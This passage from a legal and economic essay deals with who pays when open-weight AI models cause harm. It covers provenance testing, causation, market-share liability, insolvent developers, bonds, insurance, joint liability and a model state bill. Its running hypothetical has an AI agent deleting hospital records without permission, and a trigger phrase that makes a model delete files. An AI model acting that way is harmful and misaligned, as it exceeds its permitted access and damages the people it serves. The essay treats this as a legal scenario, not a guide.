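At that strictness, the method detected 79% of distilled models with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier method. It still worked after compression, but further training on unmarked data weakened it. It was designed for closed models, whose owners control the output. Someone who distils an open-weight model on their own machine would normally be training on unmarked text.

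### What a court would need

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Calabresi (1998), in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, lists the factors that the Supreme Court has told judges to consider: whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible. In 1999 the Supreme Court required judges to screen engineering and other technical evidence too. State courts may apply their own standard.

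Provenance tests do well on the first factor, since anyone with the models can repeat them. The error rate is harder to establish, because a plaintiff would want a rate measured on models similar to B's in size and purpose, after similar changes, and the published figures mostly come from small models or small samples. The plaintiff would also need the actual file, a record of who had held it since the accident, and controls that the defendant's expert could not dismiss as badly chosen.

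A model's origin can be hard to establish without such preparation. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of the weights of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their software reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with a given parent model.

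That may be enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff needs to show only that a fact is more likely than not. The plaintiff would also rarely have to rely on a provenance test alone. Download records, B's emails or B's own description of its model could support the same conclusion, and if B kept good records, they would probably persuade a jury more easily than the statistics.

### Whether the release made a difference

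Even if the victims prove that the agent ran on a derivative of A's model, they must still show but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without A's wrongful conduct. Zuchowicz's case shows the two parts of this test. A naval hospital's pharmacy told her to take 1,600mg a day of a drug, twice the maximum dose, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. The government admitted carelessness, but her husband still had to show that the drug had caused the disease and that the excessive dose was responsible, since the drug might also have caused it at the approved dose.

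For a released model, the victim must show that both the model and its developer's carelessness led to the harm. Each is hard to prove when other models are available. A defendant will say that the attacker would otherwise have used another model, and the hacker who attacked the Korean banks did use models from several companies. A would say that B could have fine-tuned another developer's weights just as carelessly. If the victims claim that A tested too little, they must also show that more testing would have led A to withhold the model, or to release a safer one whose improvements B's changes would not have undone.

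Ramakrishnan points out that these requirements give a developer that fears lawsuits a reason to prefer the riskier open release, because API logs help victims prove their case. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, sees the difficulty of linking careless testing to a particular injury as an argument for strict liability. Victims would then not have to prove that more care would have prevented the harm, but they would still have to prove that the model was involved.

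### How courts relax the proof

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts already ease the burden of proof in negligence cases when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, the injured person can rarely prove that they would have followed a warning, so courts may presume that they would have. This is called the heeding presumption. C, a business with reason to be careful, might benefit from it if A had said nothing about how easily fine-tuning could remove its model's safeguards, but it would make little sense to presume that a criminal would have heeded a warning.

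The Zuchowicz ruling went further, holding that if an act was careless because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. The careless party must then produce evidence that it did not. The court gave the example of a night-time collision in which one vehicle had no lights. The driver of that vehicle must show, for instance, that bright street lamps made the missing lights irrelevant. Zuchowicz's estate kept its award of about $1.03m, although hardly anyone had ever taken such a high dose and there were no statistics to rely on. Abraham (2013) calls Zuchowicz the most "salient and provocative" case of its kind. Ramakrishnan regards the court's wording as especially favourable to plaintiffs, but finds a milder version of the same tendency throughout negligence law.

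Judges can be this flexible partly because juries usually decide carelessness and causation together and give a single verdict. Strong proof of one tends to make up for weak proof of the other. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full damages.

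If A had skipped the tests that would have shown its model deleting data without permission, the Zuchowicz rule would help the hospital's victims a great deal, because those tests are meant to prevent corrupted records. It would help much less if A had only failed to test for something unrelated, such as weapons advice. The plaintiff in Zuchowicz still had to show that the drug caused the disease, which an expert did by ruling out the other known causes and examining when the symptoms began. A victim who cannot say which model was involved has not shown the equivalent. Other states also need not follow the ruling, because it is a federal court's reading of Connecticut law.

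### Dividing the loss by market share

California's Supreme Court has allowed some plaintiffs to win without identifying the maker of the product that harmed them. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not tell which one had supplied her mother. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), the court voted 4–3 to let her claim go ahead.

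The court started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. Each hunter was liable for the whole loss unless he could clear himself. That rule was too harsh for five drug companies out of 200, each of which probably had not supplied the pills. The court therefore adapted it for cases that meet three conditions. The defendants must have made the drug to an identical formula, the plaintiff must be unable to identify the maker through no fault of her own, and she must sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company then pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that injured her.

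Suppose a plaintiff wins $1m against three companies with 50%, 25% and 10% of the market, and the makers of the other 15% have closed.

| Company | Market share | Pays | Pays if the smallest clears itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second | 25% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Third | 10% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Closed makers | 15% | $0 | $0 |
| Plaintiff receives | | $850,000 | $750,000 |

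The court did not say how large a "substantial" share is, but it later held that a single maker with 10% of the market was not enough. In another DES case, it confirmed that a company owes no more than its own market share. Market-share liability can therefore solve the problem of an unknown maker, but the shares of defunct makers remain unpaid.

The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own product had done. This is plausible for DES because it harmed many women in similar ways, so errors in some cases would tend to offset errors in others.

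The majority's reasoning can be used to argue for applying the rule to open-weight models. The majority held that the companies had helped to make proof unavailable by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear. A developer that publishes weights likewise gives up the logs that might have identified the model.

The comparison fails in other ways. Every maker had to follow the same published formula for DES, so one company's pills were as dangerous as another's. Models differ in what they can do and in how easily people can remove their safeguards, so charging a careful developer in proportion to its market share would make it pay for other firms' carelessness. It is also unclear which models the market should include. The bank hacker probably reached a model through a reseller, so closed models might have to count as well.

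There is also no good measure of each developer's share. Drug companies recorded their sales, although the court accepted that exact shares might be impossible to establish after so long. A model's download count does not measure its use. A hosting company can download a file once and serve a million people with it, while an automated system may download the same file every day for a single user. People also copy files from each other, and nobody counts those copies. Most derivatives list no parent, so many downloads could not be credited to the right base developer. Accidents with AI agents have also so far been too few and too varied for errors in the estimated shares to cancel out across cases.

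The older rule about the hunters may be more useful. If provenance tests narrowed the source to two developers' models, and both developers had been careless in ways that could have caused the accident, a court could require each to prove that its model was not the cause. The victims would have to sue both developers and prove that both were careless.

### What better tracing would recover

Tracing would most help victims who have the model file but cannot prove which model it was derived from. In the hospital case, a reliable test could let the victims recover A's $30m as well as the $20m from C, provided they also proved that A was careless and that this contributed to the harm. Under several liability, the test would not help them recover B's $50m.

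If B were an anonymous modifier, a test on the weights would identify the model's ancestor but not the person who changed it. That name would have to come from account records, payment details or a lucky find by investigators. If B were a known firm without assets, its share would stay unpaid. The same applies to a base developer that has closed. If A were solvent but abroad, better proof could help the victims win a judgment but not enforce it.

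Some harms will remain untraceable however good the tests become, because the attacker ran a private copy of the model and left no file, no logs and little text. Only a source that does not depend on finding a culprit, such as a public fund, could pay the victims of these harms.

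## Why a developer that cannot pay takes too little care

Better tracing does not help when the defendant has no money, like B in the hospital case. A firm that could never pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

### How a firm's assets limit its caution

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) sets out the standard analysis. In his example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take all it has. Even a company with billions in the bank can be judgment-proof in this way if it can cause a large enough loss.

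In the model, a firm chooses a level of care that costs it x. An accident that does harm L happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less and less. Society does best if the firm minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so if it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. A firm with assets worth a tenth of the possible harm will therefore pay at most $10 to prevent $100 of expected harm, and a firm with few enough assets will take no care at all.

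Limited assets also distort the decision to take up a risky activity. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100m that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company considers only the $100m it could lose.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to buy insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for its $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. In the model, a risk-neutral firm never buys such a policy, and a risk-averse firm buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

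*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates defendants who cannot pay from defendants whom nobody can find, and notes that earlier writers used the same terms for both. The distinction matters for open models because the remedies differ. If victims caught one careless modifier in ten, courts could in principle restore the incentive to take care by awarding ten times the damages, so long as the modifiers they caught could pay. Higher damages have no effect on a firm that already cannot pay, and an anonymous amateur may be both hard to find and poor.

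### A $5bn developer and a $200bn accident

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5bn in assets whose AI model could cause a $200bn catastrophe. Without special precautions, the risk is 2%. A basic safety regime costs $10m and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50m and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200m and cuts it to 0.1%. Shavell's formulas give the expected cost of each choice under strict liability.

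| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Risk | Firm's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The basic regime costs the firm $10m and leaves it a 1% chance of losing $5bn, for a total expected cost of $60m. This is the firm's cheapest option, but the comprehensive regime is by far the cheapest for society. Moving to the comprehensive regime would cost another $190m and prevent $1.8bn of expected harm, but would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $45m.

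The firm pays for the basic regime, so it is not reckless. On the same figures, the advanced regime would pay for itself only for a developer worth more than $8bn, and the comprehensive regime only for one worth more than $37.5bn. A two-person company that fine-tunes models has much less to lose than any of these developers. If B had $2m when it released its derivative, the prospect of a $50m judgment would have deterred it no more than that of a $2m one.

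### Whether negligence would do better

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly for this reason. Under strict liability, spending more on safety only makes a firm less likely to lose everything. Under negligence, the firm can also escape liability by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. He concludes that negligence gives the developer in his example a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger regimes, but that its strength depends on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk.

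His own figures support only part of this. A court that weighed costs against benefits would demand the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150m more than the advanced one and prevents another $800m of expected harm. If the firm complied, it would spend $200m and owe nothing. If it kept the basic regime and accepted that it would lose any lawsuit, its expected cost would be $60m, so it would choose to be careless. In 1986 Shavell proved more generally that a firm with few enough assets acts negligently and takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

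Negligence does improve the incentives of somewhat richer firms. With these figures, a clear comprehensive standard would lead any developer worth more than $30bn to adopt the comprehensive regime, compared with $37.5bn under strict liability. Negligence can also lead the $5bn developer to take more care if juries reward partial effort. If the firm would always lose in court with the basic regime but win more than 60% of the time with the advanced one, the advanced regime would become its cheapest choice. But the comprehensive regime would not be worthwhile for this firm however lenient juries were, because it costs $200m and the firm's total exposure under the basic regime is $60m.

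Ramakrishnan gives a stronger example, in which the precaution changes how bad the accident is. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, since either accident would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it isn't liable. He also expects negligence to give a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell the leadership that good testing offers some protection from ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

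One answer from supporters of strict liability concerns whether to release a model at all. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for accidents that happen anyway, so it may release a model whose remaining danger outweighs its value. Weil argues that this is a serious gap for AI because some failures come from behaviour nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court could not name a precaution the developer had missed. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also doubts that jurors would sympathise with a developer whose defence was that it could not control its model.

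The theory is unsettled too. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that Shavell's ranking depends on treating care as effort that costs no money. If a firm pays for care out of the same assets it stands to lose, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Shavell knew about the effect and thought it unimportant. It is very small in the AI example, where a firm that has spent $200m on safety has $4.8bn left to lose instead of $5bn. This lowers the comprehensive regime's expected cost from $205m to $204.8m.

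Compensating victims is a better argument for strict liability. If the developer adopted the comprehensive regime and the accident happened despite its 0.1% probability, a jury applying negligence might award the victims nothing. Under strict liability they could claim the developer's whole $5bn, though that would cover only 2.5% of their loss. Weil would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that a developer can pay for, when the same conduct risked a harm it could not.

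Both rules also give a developer a reason to avoid finding out how dangerous its model is, since its test results can be used as evidence against it. Strict liability only partly solves this problem, because proof of recklessness would still raise the damages. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability alone is inadequate and government or independent experts need to check developers before release. A regulator that could order the comprehensive regime would not need to consider the developer's wealth, but it would need to know which precautions worked.

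### Who gets paid when a developer fails

When an American company goes into liquidation, a lender with a claim on particular assets is repaid first from those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain priority debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes. Accident victims are usually ordinary unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains with suppliers and landlords, ahead of shareholders.

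Suppose B had failed with $4m instead of nothing. A secured lender takes $3m, the lawyers and administrators $0.4m, and employees and the tax authorities $0.3m, which leaves $0.3m. The victims, who claim B's $50m share, split this in proportion with other unsecured creditors, who are owed $10m. The victims receive $250,000, or half a cent for each dollar of B's share. If B had liability insurance, the insurer would normally have to pay despite the bankruptcy, and that payment may be worth far more to the victims than anything B owned.

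Large claimants also go partly unpaid. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) gives three cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency claimed clean-up costs from companies that then went bankrupt, and recovered only a fraction of each claim. The agency had claimed $4.8bn from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6bn from Asarco and $2.1bn from Chemtura.

AI companies do fail. Builder.ai, a London company that sold app development with the help of AI and had raised more than $450m, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings after a lender seized most of its cash. Secured lenders usually protect themselves this way, by acting before other creditors can. Humane, which made a wearable AI device, sold much of its technology to HP for $116m in February 2025 and switched off the servers its devices needed at the end of that month. Its customers lost a product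 they had paid for, but the devices can no longer hurt anyone. Neither company was known for open-weight models, which people can keep using after the developer fails. Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which may make it harder for loss-making developers to raise money but is not evidence that any of them has failed.

### Claims that arrive after the company has gone

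The law gives victims little recourse when a model causes harm after its developer has closed. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, a dissolved company can generally be sued for three years. If A released its weights in 2025 and dissolved in 2026, and its model caused the hospital accident in 2031, the victims would probably have nobody to sue. Even within the three years, victims could usually recover from former shareholders only what the company had paid those shareholders when it closed.

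A company that survives bankruptcy by reorganising can shed the claims that people already hold against it. People its products have not yet injured are harder to classify. In the bankruptcy of the aircraft maker Piper, a federal appeals court held in 1995 that people who might be hurt in future crashes of planes it had already sold did not hold claims. They could still sue later, but the bankruptcy set no money aside for them. Future victims of a published model would be in much the same position, and even harder to identify, because they might never have used it.

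A parent company does not ordinarily pay the debts of its subsidiary. Courts make an exception when the owners have abused the corporate form, for example by draining the subsidiary of money to cheat its creditors. A parent is also liable for what it does itself. If A were a subsidiary and its parent had trained the model or decided to release it, the victims could sue the parent for its own carelessness, but probably not if the parent had merely owned the shares.

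Buyers have a similar protection. A firm that buys another firm's assets does not usually take on the seller's liabilities unless it agreed to, the sale was really a merger, the buyer is the same business under a new name, or the parties meant to defraud creditors. In California, a company that takes over a manufacturer's product line can also be liable for defective products the old manufacturer sold. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale free of earlier claims, although people who had no notice of the sale may be able to challenge this.

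When a closed developer goes bankrupt, its weights may be among the most valuable things the trustee can sell to pay creditors. Published weights are worth much less because anyone can download them for free. An open developer's other assets are mostly unreleased models and customer contracts, and its staff are free to leave. The victims of an open model may therefore share a smaller sum than the victims of a closed one, even if both developers spent the same amount on training.

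When a developer closes, there may also be no one left to fix the model or warn people about it. Suppose a researcher discovers in 2031 that a certain phrase makes A's model delete files. If A were still operating, it could publish a corrected version and alert the companies it knew were using the old one, and many states would require a manufacturer to warn people about a danger it learned of after the sale. With A gone, other programmers could retrain the model and share a safer copy, which they could not do with a closed model. But nobody would be obliged to do this or have a list of the hospitals that needed the safer copy.

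### Evidence from oil wells and factories

The theory predicts that firms with less to lose will do more damage, and that requiring firms to put up money in advance will make them more careful. Economists have tested both predictions in polluting industries.

In 2001, Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to hold a bond, a guarantee from a third party to pay for certain obligations if the producer does not. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences between March 2002 and February 2003, in months that the state regulator assigned. In any month of that year, he could therefore compare firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that did not yet.

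Many small producers left the industry. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the share of firms leaving rose by five to seven percentage points in the year of the change. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the share rose from 16.5% to 28.3%, but it stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth. Output at the smaller firms fell by about 5%. Firms that left before the requirement abandoned about 0.08 unplugged wells per lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 for firms that left afterwards. When firms are weighted by size, abandoned wells fell by 65% and breaches of water protection rules by 25%.

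The number of well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per active rig fell by 69%. The fall was 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to account for trends that the Texas law did not cause. The figure for water rules is less certain because it only compares Texas before and after the law.

These results came both from small firms behaving better and from riskier firms leaving the market. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record, and that the drillers with the worst records were the ones that left. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and that the production Texas lost altogether was expensive to begin with and may have cost society more than it was worth. The state already licensed every operator in the industry he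 studied, whereas no state licenses people who fine-tune models.

Akey and Appel studied a change in the opposite direction, a Supreme Court ruling that narrowed parent companies' liability. Under the Superfund law, a parent could sometimes be liable for a bankrupt subsidiary's clean-up costs. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it had actual control of the subsidiary, or merely the ability to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling changed little in regions whose courts already took the narrower view, so Akey and Appel used the factories there as a comparison group.

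The study covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary factories each, and compared factories that had the same parent and used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic material into the ground. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution came from weaker precautions rather than higher output. It was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the theory predicts, because parents had been at risk only when a subsidiary could not pay.

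This is the closest evidence for a large AI company that might release its open models through a thinly funded subsidiary. A newer study in the Strategic Management Journal found that each extra layer of companies between a business and its ultimate parent was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers.

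American states adopted their own versions of Superfund at different times, and only some imposed strict liability on polluters. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) uses these differences to compare accidental releases across states and years. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but in states that had it, smaller firms were associated with more releases. An earlier version of the paper (Austin and Alberini, 2001) suggests that small firms may have specialised in risky work because they were partly sheltered from liability.

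The main finding, that strict liability reduced releases, appeared only when the economists corrected for the fact that states had not adopted it at random. The correction is reasonable, because a state with a bad pollution problem has more reason to pass a strict law, but the result is less certain than if it had also appeared in a plain comparison.

A factory owner usually knows which chemicals it handles, and the harm happens near its own site. With an open model, a stranger may remove the safeguards even if the developer did everything right. The studies support the claim that limited assets weaken precautions, but they cannot show how much safer open models would become if their developers had more to lose.

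### Securing the money before release

A government can deal with the problem in advance by requiring a firm to show that it can pay before it operates. Compulsory insurance is one way to do this. Suppose the law made Ramakrishnan's developer buy full cover for the $200bn accident, and the insurer could see which safety regime it used. A premium equal to the expected harm would be $2bn with the basic regime, $1bn with the advanced one and $200m with the comprehensive one. Adding each regime's cost to its premium gives society's costs in the table, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime.

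But if the insurer cannot tell the regimes apart, it has to charge the same premium for all of them. The developer then gains nothing by spending money on safety, so the insurer would have to assume a 2% risk and charge $4bn. Shavell warns that compulsory cover can leave a firm less careful than no cover at all, because an uninsured firm at least risks its own assets. He expects insurers to be good at checking physical things, such as whether a firm has installed a safety device, but bad at judging conduct, such as how well it trains its staff. AI safety involves both. An insurer can confirm that a developer ran a set of tests, but would find it much harder to judge whether they were the right ones.

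No private insurer would promise $200bn for one AI accident, so a real insurance requirement would set a much lower amount, and the developer's incentive to take care would weaken again for harms above that amount.

Insurance is also no substitute for liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) criticise the idea that insurance alone would make developers bear their costs. Their paper, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments on a state-commissioned report about advanced AI. An insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so if the law excuses a developer, or victims rarely prove their claims, the premiums "would cease to accurately track risk". This matters especially for open models, because harm that nobody can trace to a developer never becomes a claim and so never raises that developer's premium.

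A minimum capital rule would require a developer to own assets of at least a set value. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules may improve decisions about risk but can also keep out people whose activity is worth the danger. His 1986 article describes a chemical plant with expected accident losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million dollars. Requiring $2m in assets would shut out an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000 but did not have $2m. For the AI developer, expected harm under the comprehensive regime is $200m and possible harm is $200bn. A rule based on the larger sum would exclude nearly every developer.

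Bonds are the cheapest form of security, but Texas shows that they can be far too small. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that plugging and cleaning up the state's wells could cost $37.9bn, while Texas holds $565m in bonds, less than 2% of that. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 they were too small to cover the average orphan well. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in Texas. A small bond can drive out careless operators and still leave the public to pay most of the cleanup costs.

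The same would be true in the hospital case. If B had needed a $10m bond before releasing its derivative, the victims would recover $60m of their $100m instead of $50m. The hospital would still be $34m short and the agencies $6m. It would be better if the bond company refused to back B because of its lack of testing, so that the derivative never reached a hospital. But anonymous uploaders would never ask for a bond, so the rule would work only if hosting sites or deployers refused models without one. Some proposals would instead make the rest of the industry pay a failed firm's debts.

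### What insurers would cover in 2026

Voluntary insurance was narrowing while proposals for compulsory insurance multiplied. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that took effect in January 2026. They let an insurer exclude claims arising from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from an ordinary business liability policy, including claims for injury and property damage. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, such as those that protect company directors. Because insurers choose whether to add these clauses, two deployers with similar businesses may have very different cover.

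Specialist policies have begun to fill part of the gap. Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sells cover for claims that arise when an AI product underperforms. This suits C, which has a finished product, a known customer and a record of how well the agent works. It suits A much less, because an insurer cannot estimate how weights will perform after strangers have changed them.

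The exclusions matter less to the hospital than they seem to, because standard business liability policies already treat electronic data as something other than physical property. C's ordinary policy might not have paid to restore the records even without them. C would need separate cover for technology errors, and the hospital could buy its own cyber insurance. Shavell points out that well-informed victims can protect themselves in this way against injurers who cannot pay. The hospital then bears the cost through its premiums, and B, which cannot pay, still has no reason to be careful. The hospital can also refuse to buy from C unless C shows proof of insurance, and C can ask the same of B, but a bank customer whose data a criminal stole with a downloaded model had no chance to require insurance from anyone.

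## Making every developer in the chain liable for the whole

Besides securing money before release, another way to protect victims from firms like B is joint and several liability, which lets victims collect B's share from the remaining firms at fault. It requires no new fund or regulator, but it works only if at least one of those firms can pay.

If the victims in the hospital case collected the full $100m from A, how much A got back from C would depend on who has to absorb B's $50m. If C owed only its own 20%, A would recover $20m and bear $80m. Courts can instead divide B's share between A and C in proportion to their fault, three to two. A would then take on $30m of it and C $20m, so A would bear $60m in total and C $40m.

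*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 California appeals court decision that rejected an equal split of an insolvent party's share. The two solvent parties were 10% and 40% at fault, and the court raised their shares in proportion, to 20% and 80%. In the hospital case, an equal split of B's share would cost A $55m and C $45m. Victims who were partly at fault may also have to absorb some of an insolvent defendant's share. Later in 1983, another California court upheld a judgment that split such a share two to one between an injured driver who was 20% at fault and a defendant who was 10% at fault. If the hospital had carelessly kept no backups, it could have to bear part of B's share.

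The joint rule also helps victims when a defendant has money but is abroad, where nobody can enforce a judgment against it. In American maritime cases, according to the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual, the other defendants cover that defendant's share, rather than the victim. If A were such a defendant and B were gone, C would owe all $100m for an accident that was 20% its fault.

### How far the states have cut the rule back

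The joint rule was once the normal American rule when several people's careless acts combined to cause one injury. State legislatures cut it back in the 1980s and early 1990s as part of a campaign to limit lawsuits, described in Bublick's *The End Game of Tort Reform* (2003). By 1987, about half the states had modified or abolished it, according to Cohen and Grabiak's report that year for Congress's research service. *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, 2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists seven states with the pure joint rule, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with something in between. The seven are Alabama, Delaware, Maryland, Massachusetts, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Virginia.

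The rules differ even among the seven states. In Alabama, careless defendants generally have no right of contribution from each other, so if the victims sued only A, A would pay the full $100m and C would pay nothing.

The states were so divided that the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out five alternative rules in its volume on dividing liability, instead of a single one. The table applies them to the hospital case, assuming that wherever A and C have to cover B's share, courts divide it between them in proportion to their fault.

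| Rule | Victims recover | A bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $100m | $60m | $40m |
| Several | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Joint and several, with uncollectible shares reallocated among everyone at fault, including the victim | $100m | $60m | $40m |
| Joint only for defendants above a set percentage of fault | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Joint or several depending on the type of damages | $100m | $60m | $40m |

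A threshold does not help the hospital. States usually set it at 50% or 51%, which only B could reach, and B has no money. Thresholds help victims when the main wrongdoer is rich and a minor one is poor. With open models, the main wrongdoer may often be the poor one, because a small modifier can do the most to make a model dangerous.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose corrupted records lead to a patient's injury, with $600,000 in economic losses and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The patient could collect the whole $600,000 from A or C, but only $120,000 of the rest from A and $80,000 from C, for a total of $800,000.

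A state's category in the chart does not settle what would happen to B's share. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer list Connecticut under pure several liability, but Nguyen and colleagues cite a statute there that reallocates uncollectible shares. In New Hampshire, a defendant less than 50% at fault normally pays only its own share, but lawyers in a building case argue in *Sidestepping the Repeal of Joint and Several Liability* that a separate clause still reallocates an insolvent defendant's share. If they are right, the hospital's victims could recover everything in New Hampshire even though A and C are each less than 50% at fault.

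Several liability is harsher still for victims in states that let juries assign fault to people who are not in court. Bublick notes that the absent person may even be unknown. A could then blame an anonymous modifier, and the victims would lose whatever share of the damages the jury assigned to that modifier.

The same problem arises when the absent person is a criminal. In a Nebraska case that Bublick discusses, two men murdered Brandon, who had reported them to the sheriff for rape and received no protection. The trial court assigned the murderers 85% of an $80,000 award for non-economic loss, so the county owed only $17,361. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed this because state law did not let courts divide damages between careless and intentional wrongdoers. Under the Restatement, anyone liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong would also owe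 the wrongdoer's share. If a court applied this to a developer that had carelessly published a model suited to hacking banks, the developer would owe the vanished hacker's share, even in a state that normally uses several liability.

Some states, including Nevada and Oregon, gave up joint liability as a general rule but kept it for spills of hazardous substances. Superfund also relies on it. Nguyen and colleagues see the state exceptions as precedents for one covering generative AI. From January 2027, Colorado courts, by contrast, will divide responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases over certain automated decisions.

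### The ARCH Act

The most direct proposal to make AI developers jointly liable is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat developing, training and releasing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm their models caused, and could not defend themselves by arguing that a model had acted on its own.

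Under the bill, harm is catastrophic if at least 100 people die, at least 500 suffer substantial injury or illness, or property damage exceeds $1bn within twelve months. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also counts. The hospital's loss is far below $1bn, and the accident killed nobody. But the bill's definition of critical infrastructure includes any asset whose disruption would have a "debilitating" effect on the state's public health. The hospital might qualify if most of a small state depended on it.

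If a court agreed, the bill would make every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain can include the base developer, anyone who did material fine-tuning and anyone who released the weights, but only if they are frontier developers. A frontier developer must have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a figure the draft lets legislatures change, and must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. B has never trained anything near that size, so it is outside the chain and owes nothing under the bill. The size test applies to the company, not to the fine-tuning, so one of the largest AI companies would be in the chain because of its other work if it had fine-tuned A's model exactly as B did.

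The bill also exempts deployers, hosts, companies that build models into their products, resellers, cloud providers, users, suppliers of data and tools, and accredited universities. C is therefore exempt, though the hospital could still sue it under other laws.

A would owe the victims the whole $100m. The bill lets A seek contribution from other frontier developers in proportion to their role in causing the harm, but there are no others in this chain. A would therefore bear the full $100m, compared with $60m under the ordinary joint rule and $30m under several liability. Joint liability has no effect when only one firm is liable, so this result comes from strict liability and the exemptions. The bill also voids contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer, so A could not use its licence to pass the loss to C. A might still seek contribution from C under ordinary state law, but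 it is unclear whether the exemption would block the claim.

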